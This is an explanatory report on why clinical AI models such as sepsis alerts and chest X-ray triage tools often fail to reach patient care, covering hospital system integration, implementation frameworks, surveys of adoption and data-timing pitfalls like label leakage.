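# Organisational and infrastructure barriers to using AI in hospitals

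## How a model's output reaches a clinician

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are about to get worse, to mark possible disease on scans and to draft clinical notes. Each tool relies on a model, a program that has learned patterns from past data such as old patient records or X-rays. Researchers have built many models, but most have never affected anyone's care. In medical imaging, the overwhelming majority of AI studies stop at a proof of concept or a test on stored data, according to Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026) in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters*. The models themselves are part of the reason, but much of it is organisational and infrastructure barriers in hospitals' computer systems, staffing and daily routines, and in how they buy, approve and pay for software.

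Predictive AI gives a score or a class for a patient, such as the risk of sepsis in the next four hours or the label "nodule" on an X-ray. Generative AI produces text or other content, such as a draft note from a recorded consultation. The difference matters to a hospital because a draft note helps with a task the doctor already had to do, while staff have to find time to act on a risk score they didn't request.

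Deployment means running a model on current patients so that its output can affect their care or the running of the hospital. A pilot is a trial use in part of a hospital for a limited time, such as one ward for three months. Many tools do well in a pilot but are never used more widely, often because nobody can connect them properly to a live clinical environment, as *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) notes.

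### The systems a model has to connect to

Most hospital staff order tests, write notes and read results in the electronic health record (EHR), the main patient record software. Radiology departments also use two other systems. The radiology information system (RIS) holds the department's requests, appointments, worklists and written reports. The picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores the images and displays them to radiologists.

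These products come from different companies, so they exchange data through shared standards. HL7 version 2 is a format for short messages that one system sends to another when, for example, a patient arrives or a result is ready. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a newer standard from the same organisation, lets a program request particular items over the web, such as one patient's latest potassium result. DICOM is the standard for medical images and the marks, measurements and findings that go with them. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, most radiology information systems still use the older HL7 messages, and FHIR is the long-term direction.

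### A sepsis score, step by step

Sepsis is the body's damaging overreaction to an infection. It affects about 49 million people a year and kills about 11 million, and fluids and antibiotics do more good the earlier they start, so many models have been built to predict it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of one, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in California. COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours.

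COMPOSER uses data recorded in the EHR during ordinary care, such as blood pressure, temperature, blood test results and the patient's medicines. It runs on Amazon's cloud servers. The hospital's integration engine, a program that passes messages between systems, sends the cloud software a continuous stream of notices about admissions, transfers and discharges so that it can track who is in the department. Once an hour the cloud software requests the current patients' data through FHIR, and the model computes a score for each patient. If a case differs too much from the training data, perhaps because somebody mistyped a value, the model returns "indeterminate" instead. The team set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier testing, about one alert in five at that setting concerned a patient who had sepsis.

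An HL7 message then writes the score into the patient's chart in the EHR, along with the factors that contributed most to it. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, but only when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that a doctor will be told immediately, in which case the nurse can message the doctor from the alert. Any of these answers silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. The team chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and could easily miss an alert that appears only in an open chart.

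The model's alerts reached nurses who could act on them, which many models' outputs never do. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and in more than half of cases they chose to notify the doctor. Over the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical forecast based on earlier months, which allowed for season among other factors. However, there was no randomised control group, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The actual death rate before launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen.

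Other hospitals deliver a model's output differently. In *Alert to Action*, a 2023 account from the Ochsner health system in Louisiana, the model came from Epic, which supplies the EHR. Ochsner spent six months checking it on local patients, sorted patients into four risk groups, and let alerts interrupt staff only for the top two. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own model, Sepsis Watch, which also draws on the EHR every hour. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) describes how staff follow its output in a separate web application. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) explains that Duke chose its rapid response nurses, who go to patients who are deteriorating anywhere in the building, to receive the output because experience with an earlier alert suggested that frontline staff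 already had too many alerts.

### A chest X-ray, step by step

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the hospital sends a copy to the cloud with a code in place of the patient's identity. There, qXR, a product of the Indian company Qure.ai, checks the image for 29 kinds of abnormality. The results return to PACS, the hospital's image storage system, as marks on the image and a classification of what the software found. A radiologist, or a radiographer trained to write reports, opens the X-ray with the marks available, agrees or disagrees with them, and writes the report. The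 report may recommend a CT scan, which shows the lungs in far more detail.

The AI result needs to be ready before the radiologist opens the X-ray. Otherwise it can't inform the reading, and the radiologist may have to amend a finished report. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore wants the AI analysis to start when the radiographer clicks "exam completed" in the radiology information system (RIS). The AI platform sends the RIS a message when the analysis finishes, and the X-ray joins the list of images waiting for a human reader only after that. The message can also carry the finding as text, such as "fracture" or "lung nodule", but the RIS needs an extra data field to hold that text, or nobody can sort the list by it.

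Some AI products return a second copy of the image with marks drawn permanently into it. Others send the marks as a separate layer that the reader can switch off, and the college prefers this for trainees, who should form their own view first. Software can also put its findings directly into the written report. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024) describes a CT system in which a dictation command inserts them. The radiologist remains legally responsible for the interpretation however the findings are delivered.

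### The people behind the connection

Clinicians decide what a score or mark should lead to, and then carry it out. IT staff set up, secure and repair the connections. Clinical informaticians, often nurses or doctors by training, make the model's output usable on screen by deciding how an alert is worded, who gets it and how often. Data scientists build the model, or test a purchased one on the hospital's own patients, and then monitor whether its performance declines as patients and treatments change. UC San Diego, for example, checks COMPOSER's performance every two weeks and tracks every input on a dashboard.

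Managers find the money and staff time and decide who is responsible for the tool. Procurement staff compare products and negotiate the contract, and they need technical advice to do it well. A hospital may buy an excellent X-ray product whose marks its PACS cannot display or whose messages its RIS cannot receive. The Royal College of Radiologists tells radiologists to check that both will work.

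The jobs overlap a good deal. At Ochsner, the IT department worked with physicians, informaticians and nurses to build the alerts and a sepsis checklist with a timer. At Duke, clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow (the order of tasks, people and decisions in a patient's care) while the model was still in development.

### Accuracy and use

A model's accuracy does not measure the work of getting its output to a clinician. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that takes language models (AI that produces text) through a diagnosis one question and one test at a time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and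 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they would normally consult, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of this size. The larger limitation is that the cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test, describes how a separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the file on each case and releases facts on request. If MAI-DxO requests a blood count, the Gatekeeper immediately returns the result as text. In a hospital, somebody has to order the test and draw the blood, and the laboratory's computer has to export the result in a form the model can read. Nobody had to connect MAI-DxO to an EHR, fit it into a shift,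 or decide what happens when its diagnosis differs from that of the doctor on duty. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Real patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

LungIMPACT tested whether a model's output led to faster care for patients. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people during the trial, and the software, qXR, had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of them, though it also produced many false marks. On randomly chosen days, qXR also flagged suspicious X-rays on the radiologists' list for immediate reading. Reports came faster on those days, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the flags and 46 without, a difference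 that chance could easily explain.

Woznitza and colleagues think reordering the X-ray list in LungIMPACT probably did not help because the trusts had limited capacity to read X-rays immediately and to arrange follow-up scans and appointments. This fits their earlier work, in which radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without AI prioritisation. Radiologists in LungIMPACT could see qXR's marks on every day of the trial, so the result is evidence against reordering the list but does not show whether the marks help.

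Reordering scans can help when a team is ready to act on the result. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment that cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. It also cites a group of stroke patients whose clot-removal procedure began 23 minutes sooner after arrival. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that a crude tool that clinicians adopt can do more good than a far stronger one that remains a research project.

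### Where the path breaks

Computing and data barriers arise when the right information cannot reach the model in time, or when the output cannot get back to the clinician. Some begin long before installation. Sokol and colleagues describe a common mistake in which developers treat a laboratory result as available from the time the sample was taken, so the model depends on information that does not yet exist at the bedside. Using a shared data standard can still require extra work. Tseng, Su and Lai (2022), in *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources for Inpatient Deterioration Detection With Time-Series Vital Signs*, found FHIR's ready-made template for vital signs insufficient for software that warns of cardiac arrest, and had to write their own specification.

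Staff barriers arise when a hospital has nobody to install a model, test it locally and keep checking it. COMPOSER ran at a large academic centre with a strong interest in sepsis and clinical computing, and Boussina and colleagues say it still needs testing in community hospitals and in places with weaker IT. Workflow barriers arise when clinicians use a tool. They tend to ignore one that takes too long, interrupts them or leaves out what they need to know.

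Organisational barriers concern ownership, money, contracts and approval, and they mostly cause delays. UC San Diego began exploring the COMPOSER project two to three years before the model went live, with backing from the department and the health system. Preparation then took about six more months and included surveys of nurses, teaching sessions, and a silent trial in which physicians reviewed the model's output before any nurse saw an alert.

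## What counts as a barrier, and what surveys and reviews show

A barrier is any feature of a hospital, its staff or its surroundings that prevents a working model from affecting care, or delays or limits its effect. If a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients and rejects it because it misses half the cases, that is a sound decision rather than a barrier, which would also have stopped a good model.

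Barriers lead to four outcomes, and each needs a different remedy. A model is blocked if it never goes live, for instance because the hospital cannot send it current data. It is delayed if it goes live later than it needed to. Contracts for chest-scan AI in English hospitals, for example, took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). A model is abandoned if staff use it for a time and then stop. It is installed but unused if it runs but few people look at or act on its output.

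Researchers who study how new practices enter routine care have terms for most of these problems. Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues list adoption (the first uptake of a tool), penetration (how far it becomes part of a service) and sustainability (how long its use lasts), among others. A blocked model fails on adoption, an unused one on penetration and an abandoned one on sustainability. The list doesn't include delay, though the paper cites a well-known estimate that research evidence takes 17 years on average to become routine practice.

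*Meeting the Moment*, a US discussion paper from the National Academy of Medicine (Adler-Milstein, Aggarwal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), describes how doctors stopped using the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, which worked from hand-written rules about disease. The programs ran outside the hospital's main systems, so doctors had to retype a long list of facts about each patient, and experts often had to update the rules by hand. Some of the programs also gave wrong diagnoses, so these barriers were not the only problem.

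Unused tools are the easiest to miss, because a hospital that owns one can truthfully say it has adopted the technology. A national audit in Norway found that 75% of hospitals had adopted telehealth (remote consultations) in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties were remote in 2013. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites the audit as an example of a wider pattern in health technology.

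### Three ways to sort barriers

Research on such failures usually lists barriers and things that help. Greenhalgh and colleagues thought these lists were a useful start but a poor explanation, since success depends on how the factors affect one another. They instead developed the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) from a literature review and six technology programmes in British health and social care, which they followed for up to three years through more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews. Most of the programmes used technologies such as video consultations and tracking devices, but one included software that predicted patients' risks.

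NASSS has seven domains: the illness, the technology, the value proposition (what the tool is worth, and to whom), the people who have to adopt the technology, the organisation, the wider context of law, policy and society, and how all of these adapt to one another over time. A team using the framework rates the difficulties in each domain as simple (predictable, with few parts), complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (changing, unpredictable and hard to break into parts). In the six programmes, complicated projects were difficult but possible, while those that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

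One of the six cases shows why a list would not have been enough. A large UK hospital trust offered Skype consultations in three specialties. By the end of the study, the clinics for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery were holding about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video, while the clinic for pregnant women with diabetes had stopped offering them. All three used the same software, but the pregnant women usually saw several clinicians from different departments, and their condition was short-term and high-risk. They also kept their own paper notes, so a clinician on a video call did not have the notes available.

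The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is older and covers any new practice, not only technology. Its developers merged the factors in 19 existing theories, according to *Implementation science in nutrition practice*. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) revised it in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, after surveying researchers who had used it. It has five domains: the innovation itself, the outer setting (laws, funding, the local area), the inner setting (the hospital), the individuals involved, and the process of putting the innovation into use. Each domain contains narrower factors, which researchers can rate as helping or hindering. *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026), a qualitative study of nurse managers, rated cost and complexity −2 each and the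 tool's advantage over existing practice +2. Of the 20 factors that came up, 13 helped and 5 hindered.

The National Academy of Medicine paper covers AI that supports diagnosis and has four domains. "Reason to use" covers clinical need and money, including whether insurers pay. "Means to use" covers data, computing and the staff who run them. "Method to use" covers workflow and training. "Desire to use" covers whether clinicians trust the tool, whether it eases their work, and their legal concerns.

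A hypothetical 60-bed hospital with no data scientists wants a sepsis alert like COMPOSER, the San Diego model that retrieves patient data every hour and alerts nurses. Below are six problems the hospital might have, classified under each framework.

| Problem | NASSS | CFIR | National Academy of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EHR cannot send vital signs every hour | Technology, organisation | Inner setting | Means |
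| Nobody on the staff can test the model on local patients | Organisation | Inner setting | Means |
| At night, no doctor is free when the nurse calls | Organisation | Inner setting | Method |
| The emergency department does the extra work, and intensive care sees much of the benefit | Value proposition | Innovation or inner setting | Method |
| Nobody knows who is liable if the alert is wrong | Wider context | Outer setting | Desire |
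| No insurer pays for the alert | Wider context | Inner or outer setting | Reason |

CFIR awkwardly groups the first three problems under one heading, although an IT department that can repair a data feed cannot hire a night doctor. The National Academy's domains separate data problems from staffing. They are less useful for liability, which they classify as a matter of clinicians' feelings although a lawyer or legislator would have to settle it.

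The columns don't show how the problems worsen each other. A hospital that can't test the model locally can't know how many false alarms it will produce, and can't reset the threshold to reduce them. Those false alarms then go to the night nurse, who already has trouble finding a doctor. Repairing only the data feed would make that nurse's shift worse. Greenhalgh and colleagues made this point about lists, and it applies equally to the domain tables that researchers produce with NASSS.

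### What the umbrella reviews found

*AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review, which collects the findings of earlier reviews instead of going back to the original studies. The team searched three databases for reviews published between 2013 and July 2025 and kept 22 that dealt with AI tools, covering 706 studies with very little overlap. Two people independently extracted each review's findings under the CFIR headings, and the team counted how many reviews listed each factor as a barrier or a help.

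The most common barrier was staff capability, which appeared in 15 of the 22 reviews. Clinicians had little experience with AI, low confidence in using it and difficulty understanding its output. Three other barriers each appeared in 13 reviews: gaps in policy and law, especially about liability; problems with the design of the tools, including unrepresentative data and neglected upkeep; and too little advantage over what clinicians already did.

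Reviews cited barriers inside the hospital almost as often. Twelve cited poor fit with existing work and systems, and 12 cited a lack of training and technical support. Eleven cited structural weaknesses, such as inadequate IT or having no formal process for evaluating AI, and 10 cited a shortage of resources. Only seven listed cost as a separate barrier, though shortages of staff or equipment are often due to a lack of money. One of the 22, a review of Chinese experience, found that large hospitals had the infrastructure and people to run AI, while smaller hospitals and rural clinics often lacked IT systems, network capacity or expertise.

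Some of the factors Gilbert and colleagues found did not clearly fit into CFIR, such as the need to keep checking and updating models after installation, and clinicians' worries about who is accountable for decisions influenced by a model. They propose adding factors like these to the framework.

Clark, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *An umbrella review of the facilitators and barriers to implementing Artificial Intelligence*, looked only at hospitals and used the NASSS framework. They screened 763 articles and included 13. The main factors were whether anyone had shown that the tool worked across departments, whether it brought measurable gains, whether staff trusted and understood it, whether there was a budget to install it, train people and maintain it, and whether national policy covered funding and regulation. Two teams using different frameworks and different selections of reviews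 arrived at much the same list. This is some evidence that the list is roughly complete, but it doesn't show which factors hinder adoption most.

### What this evidence cannot settle

A count of 15 out of 22 means that 15 reviews mention a barrier, not that the same share of hospitals face it. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that a small, weak review counts as much as a large, careful one. They rated nine reviews at 100% on a standard quality checklist and four at 50% or less. Leaving out the five weakest changed the counts by 12% to 16% in each CFIR domain but did not change their conclusions.

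The counts are also somewhat ambiguous, because the team recorded a factor as both a barrier and a help if a review did not make clear which it was. Advantage over existing practice appears as a barrier in 13 reviews and as a help in 14, which mostly shows that it is widely considered important.

Much of the underlying evidence is opinion. Five of the 22 reviews are, judging by their titles, about clinicians' experiences, perceptions, attitudes or concerns, and the studies behind them rely heavily on interviews and questionnaires. Clinicians are good at describing what annoys them in a tool they use every day, but less able to explain why another tool never reached them, because the cause may have been a stalled contract or a missing data field that no clinician heard about. Some respondents have never used clinical AI and are predicting what would bother them.

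A bigger gap is that the reviews cannot count the models that hospitals blocked. Nobody keeps a register of models that hospitals considered and then dropped, and projects abandoned early seldom produce a paper. Researchers mostly interview people at hospitals where projects got further, so early obstacles, such as having no route for live data, are probably under-reported compared with problems in daily use. Similar reasons may explain why none of the 22 reviews identified relative priority, the CFIR factor for whether a project matters more than the organisation's other work. Gilbert and colleagues say such absences may result from how authors describe barriers or how their own team extracted them.

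*Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a systematic review, found that the frequency of different barriers varied significantly between stages of implementation. The umbrella review by Gilbert and colleagues could not record the stage, so it mixes barriers to starting to use AI with barriers to continuing to use it. It also mixes settings, and the largest of its 22 reviews, with 109 studies, concerns primary care.

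Inclusion criteria can sharply reduce the evidence a review covers. Lanfranchi, Gembillo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in healthcare*, began with 10,878 records. At one step they kept only articles in journals from the top quarter of a citation-based ranking, which reduced 4,716 articles to 999. They did not assess the studies' risk of bias, reasoning that they were collecting themes rather than measuring effects. US hospitals rapidly adopted generative AI between the review's search in January 2025 and its publication in June 2026.

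### How many US hospitals use AI

Unlike the reviews, surveys of hospitals can show what share of hospitals use AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's annual IT questionnaire to measure the use of predictive AI integrated with the EHR. The questionnaire goes to hospital chief executives, with a request that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT complete it. The share of hospitals using such AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, based on usable answers from 2,425 and 2,080 hospitals respectively. Use was much higher in some kinds of hospital than in others.

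| Hospitals using EHR-integrated predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 71% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Use the market-leading EHR | 87% | 90% |
| Use any other EHR | 48% | 50% |
| 400 beds or more | 90% | 96% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 80% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |

A hospital counts as a user if it runs one model, however few people use it, so the figures don't distinguish tools in daily use from tools that are installed but unused. The answers are also self-reported, and the response rate was only 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The survey team weights the answers by features such as size, ownership and region, but a hospital with nobody in charge of AI may be less likely to reply whatever its size.

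*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the next round, which ran from April to October 2025, with 2,203 hospitals. About 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI. For predictive AI, the paper gives 66% in the text and 69% in the main table and the conclusion. The correct figure is 69%, or 1,605 hospitals before weighting, while 66% matches the share that used both predictive and generative AI (1,538 hospitals).

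The 2025 survey also found that 57% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the EHR. This figure is not directly comparable with the 71% from 2024, because both the question and the analysis changed. The 2024 question covered models embedded in the EHR or launched from it. In 2025 hospitals answered separately about AI integrated with the EHR and AI outside it, so some may have counted a launched tool as outside. The 2024 analysis also excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas the 2025 analysis counted them as non-users. No evidence suggests that hospitals switched these models off in large numbers.

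The reported growth in generative AI use needs a similar correction, but use still almost doubled in a year. Richwine and colleagues compare the 77% with 32% in 2024. The 2024 study was, by its title, about generative AI integrated with the EHR, and the nearest 2025 equivalent is 61%. That is also more than hospitals had planned. In 2024, another 25% said they expected to start within the year, which would have brought the total to 57%.

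### Which hospitals lag, and why

Small, rural and independent hospitals are often the same hospitals, so the gaps in the table above overlap. Richwine and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others are held constant. Hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. For hospitals with an EHR from Epic, the market leader, the differences were 21 and 20 points. Large hospitals were 14 points more likely than small ones to use predictive AI, and the fifth of hospitals with the best operating margins were 13 points more likely than the rest to do so.

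With other factors held constant, urban and rural hospitals differed by only 0.2 percentage points in their use of predictive AI. The raw gap in 2024 was 25 points, so rural patients still don't have equal access, but the adjusted result suggests that rural hospitals lag because of their size, finances, independence or choice of EHR. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital, were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI even with those factors held constant.

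These are associations, and the survey questions about AI use do not cover why a hospital goes without it. There are good reasons to think barriers cause the gaps, since a hospital system can spread the cost of a data team across twenty hospitals and Epic offers ready-made models inside its health record. But hospitals that pay for Epic may also have managers who care more about technology, which the regression does not measure.

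### Whether high uptake means the barriers have gone

If four in five hospitals use AI, barriers may seem to slow adoption only a little. Adoption is also rising among the groups that lag, from 31% to 37% of independent hospitals in a year and from 53% to 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds.

The kinds of AI that spread fastest are the ones that avoid the usual barriers. The most common use in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, which drafts notes from recorded consultations. It needs a microphone and a doctor willing to check the draft, but not years of well-organised records or an hourly feed of vital signs. Because the doctor was at the consultation, they are well placed to spot mistakes. Generative AI was also more common among hospitals that used only one kind, with 12% of all hospitals using generative but not predictive AI and 3% using predictive but not generative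 AI.

Other AI tools come already integrated. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got the tool only from their EHR vendor, as did 67% of those that used AI for patients' discharge summaries. After adjustment, hospitals using AI from their EHR vendor reported about 2.5 more kinds of use than other AI users. In contrast, of the 55% of hospitals that used AI to help interpret medical images, 73% relied only on sources other than the EHR vendor, such as specialist companies or their own developers.

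I would not lean too heavily on the idea that generative AI frees a hospital from its EHR, though.

The Epic advantage was about 20 points for both generative and predictive AI, which suggests that the EHR still matters for generative AI. The most likely explanation is that Epic sells generative tools too. Its customers were 42 points more likely than other hospitals to use generative AI from their EHR vendor. Richwine and colleagues also found that most of the hospital characteristics they tested had statistically similar effects on the two kinds of AI.

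Demand also complicates the comparison. A tool that takes over note-writing would be popular even if every kind of AI were equally easy to install, and the survey cannot separate the effect of easier installation from that of greater demand.

The 81% figure also gives little information about models from outside a vendor's catalogue, which include most of those that researchers publish. About half of AI-using hospitals reported AI they had developed themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adjustments to commercial products, such as writing instructions for a language model. A hospital that uses a note-drafting tool can answer "yes" to the survey even if it failed that year to connect a sepsis model built by its own university. The uptake figures are good evidence that hospitals will use AI that comes already connected to their systems, but they don't measure how many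 other models hospitals tried and failed to bring in.

### Health workers in Nigeria

Even ready-made AI tools need reliable electricity, a working network and computers for staff to use. *Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 761 health professionals across Nigeria, conducted between December 2025 and March 2026. About a third were physicians and a quarter were nurses. Asked about barriers to AI, 85% named lack of training, 71% poor infrastructure (power, equipment and space), 61% cost and 46% unreliable internet. Even so, 82% were willing to use AI in clinical work and 93% wanted formal training.

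The Nigerian percentages cannot be compared with the American ones, because the US survey asked hospitals what they use and the Nigerian survey asked individuals what they think. The Nigerian team also recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and says that people already aware of AI were probably over-represented. The share of respondents who felt adequately prepared ranged from 71% in the South West to 53% in the North East, which is strained by conflict and underinvestment.

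Barriers that people often name in surveys may have little effect on their willingness to adopt AI. Fear of losing jobs to AI was the fourth most common barrier in this survey, at 61%, but respondents who held that fear more strongly were hardly less inclined to adopt AI (correlation −0.09, where zero means no relationship). Power cuts and missing equipment limit AI use whatever staff think of it. Rabiu and colleagues conclude that hospitals there need models that can run on local machines without an internet connection, and solar-powered backup to keep those machines running.

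## Computing, data and system connections

A hospital that buys a sepsis score or a note-drafting tool from its EHR vendor usually gets the system connections with it. For any other model, the hospital or the developer has to build them. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* (Kamel Rahimi, Pienaar and colleagues) reviewed papers up to April 2022 on hospital AI that used electronic records. Of the 94 papers read in full, the review excluded 45 because nobody had put the model into clinical use, and it kept only 17 accounts of a working model.

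A live model needs data updated often enough for the decision it supports, in the same form as its training data. It also needs a computer to run on, a way to return its output to the EHR or PACS, a log, and protection against leaks and attacks. Somebody has to repair all of this when the hospital's software changes. Some failures stop the model, but the worse ones leave it running and producing wrong scores.

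### Running a model on current records

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a process much like that of COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model. The paper draws on a project at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium to predict bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins). A prediction service receives a patient's data, prepares and scores them, and returns the result to the chart. The process starts after an event, such as a new laboratory result, or on a schedule, such as every 24 hours. The EHR usually logs the exchange.

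Developers preparing data to build a model work on old records and can spend months on it. In live use, a program has to repeat exactly the same steps on whatever the record contains at that moment, with nobody checking for odd values.

How often the data need refreshing depends on the decision the model supports. COMPOSER takes new data every hour. If a hospital copies its records into a research database once a night, developers can train a sepsis model on the copy but can't run it there, because by evening the newest blood pressure would be most of a day old. Frequent updates also add traffic. If a model uses the number of occupied beds as an input, a prediction service that did the count itself would need data on every patient in the ward each time it scored one of them. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend that the hospital's database do the count and send only the result.

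### Inputs that do not exist yet

After a patient leaves an American hospital, staff read the signed notes and finalise diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. Research databases store these codes alongside blood tests and vital signs, where they look like any other input.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, built three models that predicted death in hospital from diagnostic codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The models had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Earlier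 published models that used much more of the same records performed less well.

The scores were high because many codes describe the patient's last days. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, and a code for brain death by about 113.

Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. If the patient's other codes put the risk of death at 1%, the cardiac arrest code in the stored record multiplies the odds by about 220 and raises the risk to 69%, so the model appears to have predicted the death. But six hours after arrival, the record contains only "unspecified abdominal pain". The cardiac arrest hasn't happened, so there is no code for it, and the model returns 1%. A faster data feed wouldn't help, because the missing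 code isn't in any hospital system yet.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's ICD codes as inputs, even though the database's documentation warns against it. The review covered only MIMIC studies, so the rate for models built on private hospital data is unknown.

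In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance such a model loses in realistic conditions. Their software separates when an event happened from when the information became available. They trained one model on back-dated diagnoses and another only on what was available at the time, then tested both on records limited to what the hospital would have had. On a task that stood in for predicting death, the first model scored an AUROC of 0.642 and the second 0.829. Most of the loss in this test was therefore avoidable, but only by retraining the model.

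Sokol and colleagues pointed out that laboratory results cause a similar problem if developers date them by when the sample was taken. A positive blood culture often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after a nurse draws the blood, so a model meant to make a prediction on Tuesday morning may learn from a result that arrived on Wednesday. The time of the blood draw is still the right one for deciding when an infection began.

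Nurses' entries can mislead in the same way. A nurse might dress a wound at 9:12 and record it at 11:31, after finishing the round, while the EHR fills in the planned time of 8:00. A model trained on the 8:00 timestamp learns to use information that, in live use, won't be available until 11:31. Albu and colleagues suggest dating such entries to the end of the shift if the true time of entry is missing.

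Some inputs are available at the moment of prediction but come too late to be useful. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis model that uses the start of antibiotics as an input. The model can run because the order is in the record, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics probably already suspects an infection.

Developers can avoid these errors by first deciding when the model will make its prediction. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model that runs in the EHR. Its developers used only information available on or before the date that triggers the prediction, and they excluded clinic visits in the 24 hours before an unplanned admission because those visits probably belonged to the admission. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model that predicts death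 after surgery. Data transfers worked for every eligible case, and the model was only slightly less accurate than in its original test.

### Preparing live data, and keeping it working

Even when the inputs exist, hospital systems store them inconsistently. Albu and colleagues list more than 40 problems, many of them small. One system may record a newborn's length in centimetres while another records an adult's height in metres. A catheter may appear as "CVC" in one ward and "central venous catheter" in another, so a query for one name misses patients recorded under the other. A laboratory may report a clotting test as ">7650" because the machine can't measure higher, and a program that accepts only numbers may discard the result even though it is extremely abnormal.

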